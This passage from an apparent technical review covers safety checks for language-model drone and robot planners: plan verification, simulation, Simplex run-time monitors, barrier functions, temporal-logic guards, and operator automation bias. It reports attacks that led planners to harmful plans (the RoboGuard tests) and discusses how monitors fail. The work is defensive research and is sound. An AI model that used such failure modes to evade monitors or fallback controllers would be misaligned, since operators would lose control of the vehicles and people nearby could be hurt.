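The drawback of a fixed set of commands is that the drone can't do anything nobody has written a command for. In Yuan and colleagues' system, a pilot can add that "this is an urgent medicine delivery", but the form has no field for urgency, so the route planner ignores it. If a snowstorm approaches an airport, the pilot has to remove that airport by hand. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) moved their planner for farm robots from orchards to vegetable fields and had to expand its list of actions from five to nine so that the robot could plant seeds.

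A short list of commands can still allow almost anything, so the amount of freedom within each command matters as much as the number of commands. Crase and colleagues give the example of a drone that patrols 100 kilometres of coastline for sharks. With a single "fly to these coordinates" command, a model could write hundreds of waypoints along the shore, but a checker given only these coordinates couldn't tell whether they followed the beach. A "follow the coast" command is easier to check because its meaning is built in, though someone has to program it first.

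Earlier systems gave the model even more freedom. Some had it write ordinary Python code. TypeFly, which appeared in late 2023, replaced Python with a compact language called MiniSpec, mainly so that the model could answer faster. Uysal and colleagues object to both approaches because each mission is a new program that someone has to check. With a fixed list of commands, most of the checking happens before the first mission.

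### The right route to the wrong fence

Now suppose that the farm has two north fences, one along the northern edge of the property and one on the north side of a paddock from which cattle escaped this morning. The farmer means the paddock fence, but the map uses "north_fence" for the one at the edge of the property, and the model picks that. Every command is valid, the route stays inside the geofence and the battery is sufficient, so the drone completes the flight without a fault but photographs the wrong fence.

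A plan like this is hard to catch because the checks compare it with rules, not with what the farmer meant. Yuan and colleagues tested how well eight models could extract details such as places, times and names from 300 everyday conversations in a public benchmark. Six of the eight produced correctly formatted output more than 99% of the time, but the share of correct values ranged from 70% to 87% across all eight. The best model got the format right 99.9% of the time and still got more than one value in eight wrong. The figures would probably differ for conversations about flights, but a perfect format still wouldn't show that the values were correct.

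In *AeroEval*, Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026) found a similar gap in drone programs that a model wrote for deliveries, surveys and inspections. Of 293 programs, 151 passed three checks: valid syntax, valid function calls and, as judged by the same model, a match with the request. Only 48 of those also behaved correctly in simulation. Some delivery programs flew the drone into a building. Farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field, and tower inspections left gaps between passes. A fixed list of commands would have prevented the invalid function calls but not these mistakes.

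One possible remedy is to have a second model interpret the request independently. In Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system, one model writes the plan and another writes a formula in temporal logic, a notation for specifying which events must happen and in what order. A third model, from a different company, reads a few example runs and decides whether the formula matches the request. A program called a model checker then searches every possible run of the plan for any that breaks the formula.

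This worked in 63 of 70 attempts at 14 missions. A mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five attempts when the instructions gave exact numbers, such as "less than 30°C", but in only two when they used vague words such as "low". The extra models also caught some ambiguities. For example, "Take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean two readings per tree, one per tree or two between them, and the third model rejected a formula based on a misinterpretation.

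But one farmer asked for a 300-foot row in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The model had the dimensions and still planned the row, which would have taken the robot out of the field. An ordinary geofence would have stopped it. A mission that appears to be the same one was counted as a success in all five attempts because the plan matched the request. The proof shows that a plan follows the request, but not that the request makes sense. It would also succeed if both models confused the two north fences in the same way.

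Formal rules are more useful for limits that apply to every mission. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026), a real drone on a search-and-rescue exercise followed a plan with a rule that kept it out of all no-fly zones throughout.

### What read-back catches

A system that uses a language model to plan a drone's flight can show the plan to the operator before takeoff. In *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (2026), for instance, the system sends nothing to the drone until the user confirms the generated instructions.

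Whether the read-back works depends on its form. If the drone replies, "I will inspect the north fence and return," the farmer will agree, because those are the farmer's own words. A map of the actual waypoints, like the one on the approval screen described earlier, would reveal the mistake at a glance. Showing the formal version of a plan is much less helpful than showing a map. In *STL* (2023), 62 people judged whether formal rules would always make a team of robots win a game of capture the flag, and they were right only 45% of the time.

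An operator who is wrong about the facts can approve a bad plan even with a good map. The farmer who overestimated the length of his field might well have approved a 300-foot row. An operator is also unlikely to notice that one height out of forty is wrong. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) recommends that benchmarks measure the burden of human approval as well as plan quality.

### What simulation catches

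Simulating the plan shows its effects, including those that are hard to see in a list of commands. Crase and colleagues point out that the ground laptop can run the simulated aircraft, and that switching to the real one can be as simple as changing the network address that receives the commands. An operator could also test a new order in simulation while the drone is in the air.

Astu and colleagues tested a system that ran each program in a simulator, had a language model compare the flight with the request, and returned any faults to the model that had written the program. With up to three rewrites, checking only the program gave a success rate of 44%, checking only the flight gave 56%, and doing both gave 88%, each over 50 runs. Using a better model made less difference. Without any checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 42% of 50 runs, compared with 34% for the older o3-mini.

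The 88% success rate is probably an overestimate, because a run counted as a success when the system's own checks accepted it. Experts rejected 12 of the 15 flights they reviewed, including three that the language model had accepted. The simulator had recorded the flights correctly, but the model misinterpreted the records. Geometric calculations would be a more reliable way to check properties such as height and distance from buildings, but Astu and colleagues didn't use them for these missions. Simulation can also be slow. Generating an accepted program for the hardest mission, a radio-tower inspection, took up to about 2.4 hours.

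In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) built simulations automatically from a robot's scan of its surroundings and asked people to predict whether plans would work. Watching the simulation improved their accuracy by up to 18% for plans that the robot couldn't carry out, such as picking up several blocks at once with a single arm. The simulation could display an error message in those cases, so the result is little evidence that watching helps people spot plans that run smoothly but do the wrong thing.

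The plan with the wrong fence is an example. The simulator uses the same map as the planner, so the simulated drone flies along the edge of the property without any error. To catch the mistake, the farmer would have to watch the simulation and recognise the place, which makes it a slower form of read-back.

| Mistake | Format check | Geofence and battery checks | Route on a map | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
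| Command that doesn't exist | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Row longer than the field | No | Yes | Only if the operator knows the field's size | Yes, if it includes the boundary |
| Path through a building | No | Only if the building is in a no-fly zone | Possibly | Yes, if it includes the building |
| Wrong fence | No | No | Usually | Only if the operator watches |
| Faulty altitude sensor | No | No | No | Only if someone simulates the fault |

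Ludwig and colleagues' flights illustrate the last row. The team had simulated similar missions extensively, but the refusals to take control appeared only with real aircraft. When the model refused, the operator kept repeating the command, and the team concluded that the system needed clearer confirmations and another way to take control. They solved the problem by changing the model's instructions between flights, which is possible in a trial with safety pilots but not during a delivery.

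All these checks also depend on the world staying the same after the plan is approved. If someone parks a tall truck beside the fence while the drone is on its way, the planned route still passes through that spot, and only software that monitors the flight can prevent a collision.

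## Independent monitors and fallback controllers

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified program monitors a complex one that engineers can't verify, and limits or replaces the complex program's commands when the vehicle gets close to danger. Engineers can use this method with a language model without proving that the model behaves well.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Most run-time assurance goes back to Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. An untrusted controller normally runs the vehicle. A monitor continually checks the vehicle's state, and a switching rule gives control to a verified fallback controller when that state gets too close to danger. The fallback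 may do something as basic as braking to a hover.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they haven't. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change anything in it, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time and the list is in order, which takes a single pass to check, the system uses the result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if someone replaces the fast program.

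A flight command is hard to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's monitor only checks whether the vehicle would still be in a state that the fallback controller can handle. It rejects any command that might take the vehicle out of those states and accepts all others, so it would not stop a language model from using a drone to photograph the wrong fence.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on the simpler control laws of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle. Sha also describes a flight-control system in which a level A autopilot takes steering commands from a guidance system certified only to level C. Aviation therefore allows less trusted software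 to send commands to more trusted software, but even level C requires far more evidence than anyone can produce for a language model.

A second language model would make a poor fallback, even if it came from a different company. According to Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, reliability depends less on how different the components are than on whether one of them is simple and reliable. Engineers must also keep the complex software from corrupting the simple component or making it run late, which is easier if the monitor runs on a separate board from the language model.

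### Acting before the boundary

A monitor that watches a moving drone has to act while the drone still has room to stop before the geofence. DroneServer's geofence instead rejected distant targets before the drone set off.

Suppose that the drone is flying toward the fence at speed *v*, that the monitor and motors take *t* seconds to react, and that the drone then brakes at a rate *a*. It travels *v* · *t* during the reaction. Braking takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*):

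stopping distance = *v*²/(2*a*) + *v* · *t*

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, this gives

10²/(2 · 5) + 10 · 0.2 = 10 + 2 = 12 metres

The monitor therefore has to take over at least 12 metres before the fence. At 20 metres per second, the drone needs 44 metres. If the reaction depended on a language model that took three seconds to answer, the drone would need 40 metres even at the lower speed.

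The 12-metre figure also assumes that the drone holds a constant speed until it brakes, but an untrusted controller might be accelerating toward the fence. If the drone speeds up by 5 metres per second squared during the 0.2 seconds, it starts braking at 11 metres per second and needs 14.2 metres to stop. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the stopping distance increases from the original 12 metres to almost 19. Engineers have to set the threshold for the worst combination they expect, so a well-designed monitor will often intervene when the drone would have stopped in time anyway.

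### What ASTM F3269 adds

Sha's design became the basis of ASTM's aviation standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only how uncrewed aircraft fly. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving during development that a complex function is safe.

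*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the revision of the standard, to which several of them contributed. Before relying on a monitor, a developer must show that all the parts surrounding the complex function meet the assurance level that the function itself would have needed. If a language model took over a level A function, the monitor, the switch and the fallback would all have to reach level A. This would take less work than assuring the model, because those parts are much simpler.

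The developer also has to check that every condition in which the complex function may operate has a monitor that can detect a problem and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer has to add it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, if a drone relies on satellite navigation, its geofence and hover may work outdoors but not in a warehouse where it receives no signal. Without them, the drone isn't allowed in the warehouse, even if the language model could fly it well there.

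In F3269, an input manager checks data from unverified components for consistency before the monitor uses it. If several monitors trigger at once, the system needs a priority rule so that the switch receives only one instruction. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn about rapid switching back and forth near the threshold. A designer could avoid this by having the fallback take over 12 metres from the fence and return control only when the drone is 20 metres away.

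For language models, the most useful provision may be that developers can update the complex function after approval with few changes to the certification. A drone company could then adopt a new model without producing all the evidence again. ASTM expects the practice to help regulators accept functions that are hard to certify by traditional methods, but a regulator still has to agree.

### Changing a command as little as possible

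A Simplex switch replaces the untrusted controller completely, whereas a filter based on a control barrier function changes the controller's command only as much as safety requires.

Engineers start by choosing a function *h*(*x*) of the vehicle's state *x* that is zero or more when the vehicle is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set contains all the states where *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. They then require every command to satisfy

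rate of change of *h* ≥ −α · *h*

where α is a positive constant. (The general theory allows certain other functions of *h* on the right-hand side.) This means that *h* may fall quickly while the vehicle is far from danger, but ever more slowly as it gets close. When *h* reaches zero, it may not fall at all. A vehicle that starts in the safe set then stays there, a property that mathematicians call forward invariance.

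In one dimension, let *h* be the drone's distance from a wall minus a two-metre margin, and let *u* be its speed toward the wall. Since *h* falls at the rate *u*, the condition becomes

−*u* ≥ −α · *h*, or *u* ≤ α · *h*

With α = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at up to 5 metres per second when *h* is 10 metres, 2 when *h* is 4 and 0.5 when *h* is 1. Even if the model always commands a faster approach, *h* shrinks as *h*(0) · e^(−0.5*t*), which never reaches zero.

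The filter picks the permitted speed closest to the one the model requested:

*u* = the smaller of *u*(model) and 0.5 · *h*

If the model commands 4 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until *h* drops below 8 metres. After that, it gradually slows the drone down. A command to back away always passes unchanged. In two or three dimensions, the filter reduces only the part of the velocity that points toward the wall, so the drone can keep flying alongside it.

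The value of α has to match the drone's braking ability. With α = 2, the filter would allow 10 metres per second when *h* is 5 metres, but a drone with the braking ability given above needs 10 metres to stop from that speed. The mathematics would still be correct for an idealised drone that changes speed instantly. With α = 0.5, a drone flying at up to 10 metres per second never has to brake harder than 5 metres per second squared to stay within the limit.

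### A barrier check on a language model's decisions

A language model usually outputs an action such as "evade to the left", not an exact velocity. *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each action as a cone of possible directions. The drone might stray up to 10 degrees from the intended direction when tracking precisely, for instance, or 60 degrees in an emergency manoeuvre. A safety check predicts the drone's position for the directions in the cone and classifies the action as hazardous if, in the worst case, the drone would come closer to any obstacle than the safety margin allows.

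In SAGE-LLM, a controller trained by reinforcement learning flies the drone as long as its actions pass the safety check. If an action fails, a second controller takes over to avoid the obstacle. This fallback also uses a language model and nobody has verified it, which is an important difference from Simplex, where the fallback is verified.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system in simulated chases, in which one drone had to intercept another among five spherical obstacles. It succeeded in 90% of them, and 92% of the flights contained no dangerous moment. The best conventional method designed for safety reached 64% and 80%. They also placed the obstacles at random and removed parts of the system, including one that looks up tactics in a knowledge base:

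| Barrier check | Knowledge base | Successful chases | Flights without danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 45% |
| No | No | 50% | 60% |

The knowledge base made the drone better at chasing but apparently also made its flights more dangerous. The barrier check then made them safer than they were before the knowledge base was added. All the percentages in the table are multiples of five, which suggests only about 20 flights per row. If so, the check raised the number of danger-free flights from 9 to 17 out of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

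Zhao and colleagues describe the check as providing provable safety, yet three in 20 flights of the complete system still ran into danger. One likely reason is that the proof covers the action the model chose but not the separate controllers that fly the drone. Safety also varied with the choice of model, which a complete guarantee would have prevented. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, only 65% of flights were free of danger, compared with 85% for the largest version.

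### Checking a plan against a rule

Barrier functions suit dangers that engineers can express as a distance or a speed. For rules about events and their order, temporal logic works better. "Never enter zone B while people are present" looks like this:

G (people_in_B → ¬ enter_B)

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that here has two states, "rule kept" and "rule broken". The program then checks the plan one step at a time. For example, the plan might be to fly to A, enter B and land at C, while the map shows people in B. The automaton then moves to "rule broken" at the second step, and the program rejects the plan. The same plan and map always produce the same result.

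The rule has a gap that is easy to miss. If a person walks into B when the drone is already there, the drone can stay, because it isn't entering. The engineer needs another rule:

G (people_in_B ∧ drone_in_B → F leave_B)

Here ∧ means "and", and F means "eventually". F sets no deadline, so a drone that leaves after an hour still obeys the rule, though some versions of temporal logic can add a time limit. The check must also run again whenever the map changes, since people may enter B after the plan has passed the check.

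### Rules that experts confirm

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which people write safety rules in English. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic, and an expert confirms that the formulas are correct. An automaton then checks each action the robot's planning model proposes. If an action would break a rule, the system blocks it, gives the planning model the reason and prompts it for another action.

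In a simulated home, Yang and colleagues gave a GPT-4 planner 20 household tasks with one to five rules each. The table shows the share of runs in which the robot never broke a rule:

| Arrangement | Rules about rooms only | Rules about rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner doesn't know the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Planner receives the rules in its instructions | 56% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, rules not confirmed by an expert | 84% | 94% |
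| Safety Chip, rules confirmed by an expert | 100% | 100% |

With confirmed rules, the planner also completed 98% of its tasks. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, the Safety Chip again kept every rule, while a planner given the rules only in its instructions did so in 34% of runs. With more than five rules, that planner never kept them all.

GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones probably follow written rules better. The perfect scores are also partly a result of how violations were measured, because the same confirmed formulas both blocked actions and defined violations. The simulator supplied the true position of every object, and in the robot test Yang and colleagues assumed no mechanical failures. The difference in results between confirmed and unconfirmed rules is more informative. With unconfirmed rules, the robot broke a rule in up to 16% of runs because the translation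 was wrong, even though the checking software worked.

### Rules that a language model writes

An expert can't confirm rules for every room a robot might enter, so Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to generate rules for each place. A designer supplies a few general rules, such as not harming anyone. A language model takes these rules, a description of the robot's functions and the robot's current map, and writes specific rules as temporal-logic formulas. The model isn't given the user's request, so a malicious user can't prompt it to write weaker rules. Ordinary software then checks the planner's proposed plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it violates any of them.

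RoboGuard's rules depend on the map. In one test with a real robot, a request would have led to a collision with a person who was not on the map at first. RoboGuard let the robot explore, and once the robot had detected the person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that stopped it from driving to where the person was.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with requests for seven kinds of harm, running 210 trials for each type of attack. Without RoboGuard, the most successful attack made the planner produce the harmful plan 92.3% of the time. With RoboGuard, that fell to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings and adapt to them, the rate was 5.2%. All ten harmless tasks still succeeded. On the real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, but with a sample that small, the true failure rate could be up to about 8%.

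A theorem guarantees that RoboGuard's software always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the planner proposes. This guarantee holds even when the formulas are wrong, so the failures must come from the formulas. In some tests, for example, the formulas had to account for the fact that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the rule-writing model had to produce formulas without reasoning first, the rate of harmful plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments, and to 25.7% when the model's output was also more random.

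The weakness is more apparent with longer requests. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) combined harmless and dangerous tasks in the same instruction. In one example, RoboGuard accepted a plan that left an oven on with its door open, while another guard refused the whole request, including the harmless task of putting an oven mitt on the counter.

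The RuleGraph system splits a request into parts, drops the dangerous ones, plans separately for each relevant rule and then merges the plans. It carried out no harmful plan in 97 long requests and completed the legitimate part in about 84% of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of harmful plans could still be as high as about 3%. RuleGraph offers more chances to catch a mistake, but it can't guarantee catching one because it relies on language models to judge whether a plan obeys the rules.

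### Learned components that help without being trusted

Run-time assurance usually keeps the output of learned components out of the safety layer. This can make the safety layer very cautious, as Sha and others found with Perception Simplex, a system for self-driving cars. Its verified detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and is guaranteed to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. The car's speed is limited because it must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. With the braking and reaction time from the drone example, a vehicle that can reliably detect obstacles up to 30 metres away must not exceed about 16 metres per second.

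The detector can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may make an emergency stop for something parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use lane boundaries from the learned driving system. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only eases off the throttle for one in the next lane.

To determine which learned outputs the safety layer can use without losing its guarantee, Bansal and colleagues represent the software as a graph in which faults spread along arrows. The safety layer is meant to catch mistakes in learned obstacle detection. It may use lane detection if neither detector depends on the other, because a faulty obstacle detector then can't corrupt the lane information. It may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, since a single fault there could cause errors in both the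 obstacle detector and the safety layer.

Synergistic Simplex makes fewer unnecessary stops than the older Perception Simplex, but it gives less protection if lane and obstacle detection fail together, a case in which neither system guarantees safety. Suppose that the lane fault alone causes an accident with probability 0.1, that a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 if nothing catches it, and that the lane fault misleads Synergistic Simplex's safety layer with probability 0.5. With these invented numbers, the model of Bansal and colleagues gives an accident risk of 10% with Perception Simplex, 32.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 55% without a safety layer.

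In simulation, the researchers made the driving system miss an obstacle in the next lane. The car completed 1 of 10 runs with Perception Simplex and 7 of 10 with the safety layer that uses lane information, and it did not collide with anything in either case. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it every time without a safety layer. With either layer, the car stopped every time but never finished the route.

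In a different simulator, the safety layer instead alerted the planner to the obstacle it had missed, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough. The researchers have not yet tested communication in both directions in one system.

The weak point is that lane and obstacle detection may not be independent. In the main test, a single end-to-end driving model produced both from the same camera and lidar data, so one fault could plausibly affect both. A language model that advised a drone's safety layer would create the same problem if it also planned the route. It would be safer to let the model only add restrictions, such as a warning that a flat surface is a road. A false warning could then make the drone avoid a good landing site but couldn't make it ignore a no-fly zone.

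### What the proofs assume

None of these proofs contains an assumption about how the untrusted controller behaves, so they apply equally to a good language model, a bad one and one that an attacker has manipulated. They do make assumptions about everything else:

| Method | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | The drone stops before the fence | Position and speed are correct, and braking and reaction time are no worse than planned |
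| Barrier function | *h* never falls below zero | The drone starts in the safe set, the model of its motion is exact, and a command that meets the condition always exists |
| Temporal-logic check | The plan breaks none of the formulas | The map is correct, and each action does what its description promises |
| Simplex, as Bansal and colleagues prove it | Every action the system selects meets the safety condition | The check never approves an unsafe action, and a safe fallback is always available |

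Bansal and colleagues also assume that no sensor fails and that obstacles don't move, though the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away from the car. The second assumption would often be false for a drone flying near people and traffic.

In every row, the proof also depends on someone having chosen the right fence, function or formula. It can't show that the rule covers what people wanted to prevent.

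### Where monitors fail

A monitor enforces only the rules it has, and a monitor on one vehicle can miss a danger that involves several. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which four military vehicles each gathered one permitted piece of information about a facility. Together, the pieces formed a complete profile, which their orders prohibited. Each vehicle's monitor reported no violation, and only a monitor for the whole mission detected one. That monitor also reports "unknown" when messages are missing, whereas a simpler central monitor gave false all-clears. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their system would still miss a harmful goal that the mission's rules don't cover.

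A monitor can also apply the right rule in the wrong place if the drone's position estimate is wrong. Suppose the estimate puts the drone 15 metres farther from the fence than it really is. When the monitor intervenes at an estimated distance of 12 metres, the drone is already 3 metres past the fence, and it stops 15 metres past it. Comparing the estimate with another sensor's reading can reveal the error, unless both sensors are wrong in the same way.

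Some hazards depend on what things are and what people are doing with them. A barrier function can keep a robot's arm half a metre from a person, but it can't tell whether the person has asked for the knife the arm is holding. Engineers could use a learned model to judge such situations, but then the monitor would no longer be simple or verified. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 13 detectors based on vision-language models judged whether robots had completed their tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

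A language model that writes the rules can recognise more of these hazards, as RoboGuard does, but it can also overlook them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, would let such models draft rules and descriptions of the world but have independent tools check them. They recommend that the models "do not directly control" the vehicle and that a Simplex layer protect it while it runs. They still list writing specifications and ensuring the accuracy of the symbolic maps among the unsolved problems.

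The fallback itself can be dangerous. Landing immediately is a sensible response to many faults, but not above a motorway. Hovering avoids the traffic only until the battery runs out, and returning home doesn't work if the drone has lost its position. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German feasibility study of cargo drones in which the flight is ended if the aircraft crosses its geofence. This is sensible on that route, which runs over unpopulated land with a fence that keeps the aircraft away from towns, but ending a flight over a town could kill someone.

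F3269 allows several fallbacks, and NASA researchers whose work led to the standard have studied when a system should sacrifice the vehicle to protect people. But a drone must be able to recognise a road, a roof and a playground to choose between them, and the most capable software for that usually uses machine learning. Engineers can reduce the problem by marking landing sites on the map before the flight and keeping the drone within reach of one. They also have to make sure the site is clear of obstacles such as parked trucks.

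## Language models as advisers to operators and engineers

Many engineers avoid the need for monitors and fallback controllers by not letting the language model send commands. Instead, the model summarizes flights, explains faults or drafts tests, and a person decides what to do with the result. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model writes a daily disaster report from the logs of several drones. Developers rated this use among the most mature.

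### From a flight log to a diagnosis

Faults can be hard to find in a flight log because the autopilot compensates for them. If an aileron (a hinged surface on the wing that rolls the aircraft) jams, the autopilot moves the other surfaces to keep the wings level, so the aircraft's attitude looks almost normal.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TGTV*, describe a system for fixed-wing drones in which the language model is the last step. Smaller neural networks learn how the sensor readings normally change over time and in relation to each other, then score each short stretch of a flight by how unusual it is. Another calculation estimates how much each sensor and moment contributed to the score. The program lists the results as numbered evidence, such as the suspect sensors, the time span and the flight conditions. The language model writes a diagnosis from this evidence and must cite it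 by number.

On recorded flights that the networks hadn't trained on, the system found 90.2% of the abnormal stretches. Its diagnoses of whole flights had a recall of 94.3%, so it missed about one fault in 18. An engineer who reads that an aileron jammed can follow the citation back to the telemetry, but still has to judge whether that evidence supports the diagnosis before deciding whether to replace a part.

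### Alerts during a flight

Dharmalingam's dissertation, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Adaptive and Secure UAV Control*, reports 92.6% accuracy for Aero-LLM, a system that detects attacks and faults. TimesNet, a smaller neural network that isn't a language model, checks the telemetry for anomalies. In a test with a false value in one sensor channel, its accuracy was 84.4%.

The language models check network traffic by predicting the header of the next packet. A model with 350 million parameters got every field right in 53.2% of packets, and one with 1.3 billion did so in 47.3%. Most of their mistakes were in a single field.

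Dharmalingam argues that a language model's main advantage is that it can explain an alert. For example, the explanation might be that a jump in the GPS position coincided with radio interference, which suggests an attack rather than a drifting sensor. The dissertation doesn't measure how often such explanations are correct.

Aero-LLM also does more than advise, because its onboard part can block commands that look suspicious. A false alarm could therefore stop a legitimate order to return home before anyone has seen the alarm.

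### Looking for flaws in the autopilot

A model can also help long before takeoff by looking for mistakes in the autopilot's code. *Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for PX4 and ArduPilot. Ordinary software first traces which parts of the code each MAVLink command affects. GPT-5.4 found a known flaw in all three attempts when given only the relevant code, but in none when given the full source files.

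One LLM agent then proposes possible flaws, a second writes a test for each and runs it on a simulated aircraft, and a third reads the log to see whether the predicted misbehaviour occurred. Two experts check what remains.

| Stage | Possible flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| An agent proposes flaws | 428 |
| The system drops those that need hardware the simulator lacks | 193 |
| An agent reads the test logs | 147 |
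| Two experts check the results | 107 |
| The researchers merge duplicates | 105 |

The experts rejected 40 of the 147 reported flaws they received, or 27%. Developers who had trusted the agents would have changed flight software to fix flaws that didn't exist.

The agents also miss real flaws. In a separate test, the log reader overlooked 6 of 25, although all 25 came from the confirmed list and it had presumably caught each one before. Some of the 46 it rejected in the main run may therefore be real.

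The results are still valuable because eight of the flaws involve safeguards. For instance, PX4 doesn't reliably recheck a loaded mission when the operator adds a no-fly zone, so the drone can fly into the zone. This is a serious problem for designs that rely on a geofence to contain a language model. A wrong suggestion from the agents wastes some of the experts' time but doesn't change the autopilot.

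### Settings and safety rules

An autopilot has many adjustable settings, including the gains of its control loops. Its developers recommend a range for each, but some combinations of recommended values still make a drone unstable, so checking each value against its range isn't enough.

*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the type of problem, the current settings and the recommended ranges, and asks for better values. In simulated ArduPilot flights with 1,421 bad configurations, DeepSeek solved the problem in 97% of cases and Qwen in 82%. The program uploads the new values during the flight without asking anyone, so the model changes how strongly the attitude loop reacts, although it doesn't control the motors directly. The program also instructs the model to leave out explanations. The suggestions would be advice if an engineer tried them in a simulator first.

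Ferrando proposes using LLMs as advisers in run-time monitoring in two ways. They would draft safety rules from plain English and predict what is likely to happen next so that a monitor can act earlier. For example, after a pedestrian appears near a crossing, a model might predict that the car will brake. Formal software would still build and enforce the monitor. If a prediction looked unreliable, the monitor would discard it and use only what it had observed.

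The proposal includes no measurements. The two jobs also carry different risks, because a monitor can discard a doubtful prediction but will enforce a badly drafted rule as written. The Safety Chip enforced such rules when no expert had confirmed them.

### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it deserves questioning. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

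Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, had 57 people with some experience of AI check 20 verdicts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. Six of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. The others could also examine the evidence, either on a dashboard or by asking a chatbot.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
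|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first judgements that people kept when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved the final decisions, but they also made people less likely to stand by a correct judgement. The people with the chatbot were supposed to check the system's verdicts, but they scored 71%, barely more than the 70% they would have scored by accepting every verdict.

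Military cadets resisted wrong advice much better in an experiment by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them advice, and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. In easier rounds with wrong AI advice, the cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the others 18.2%. (The paper also gives 3.9% and 9.0%, but those shares include rounds in which the AI was right.)

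Training may explain the cadets' advantage, though the experiment can't establish that. Both groups probably benefited from being able to compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide. Network data is much harder to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

People also need to find out when the advice was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time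 and the right one 67%. A drone operator soon notices a bad estimate of battery life, but may never learn that the model gave the wrong cause for a vibration.

Better models won't necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

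### Khlaaf's objection

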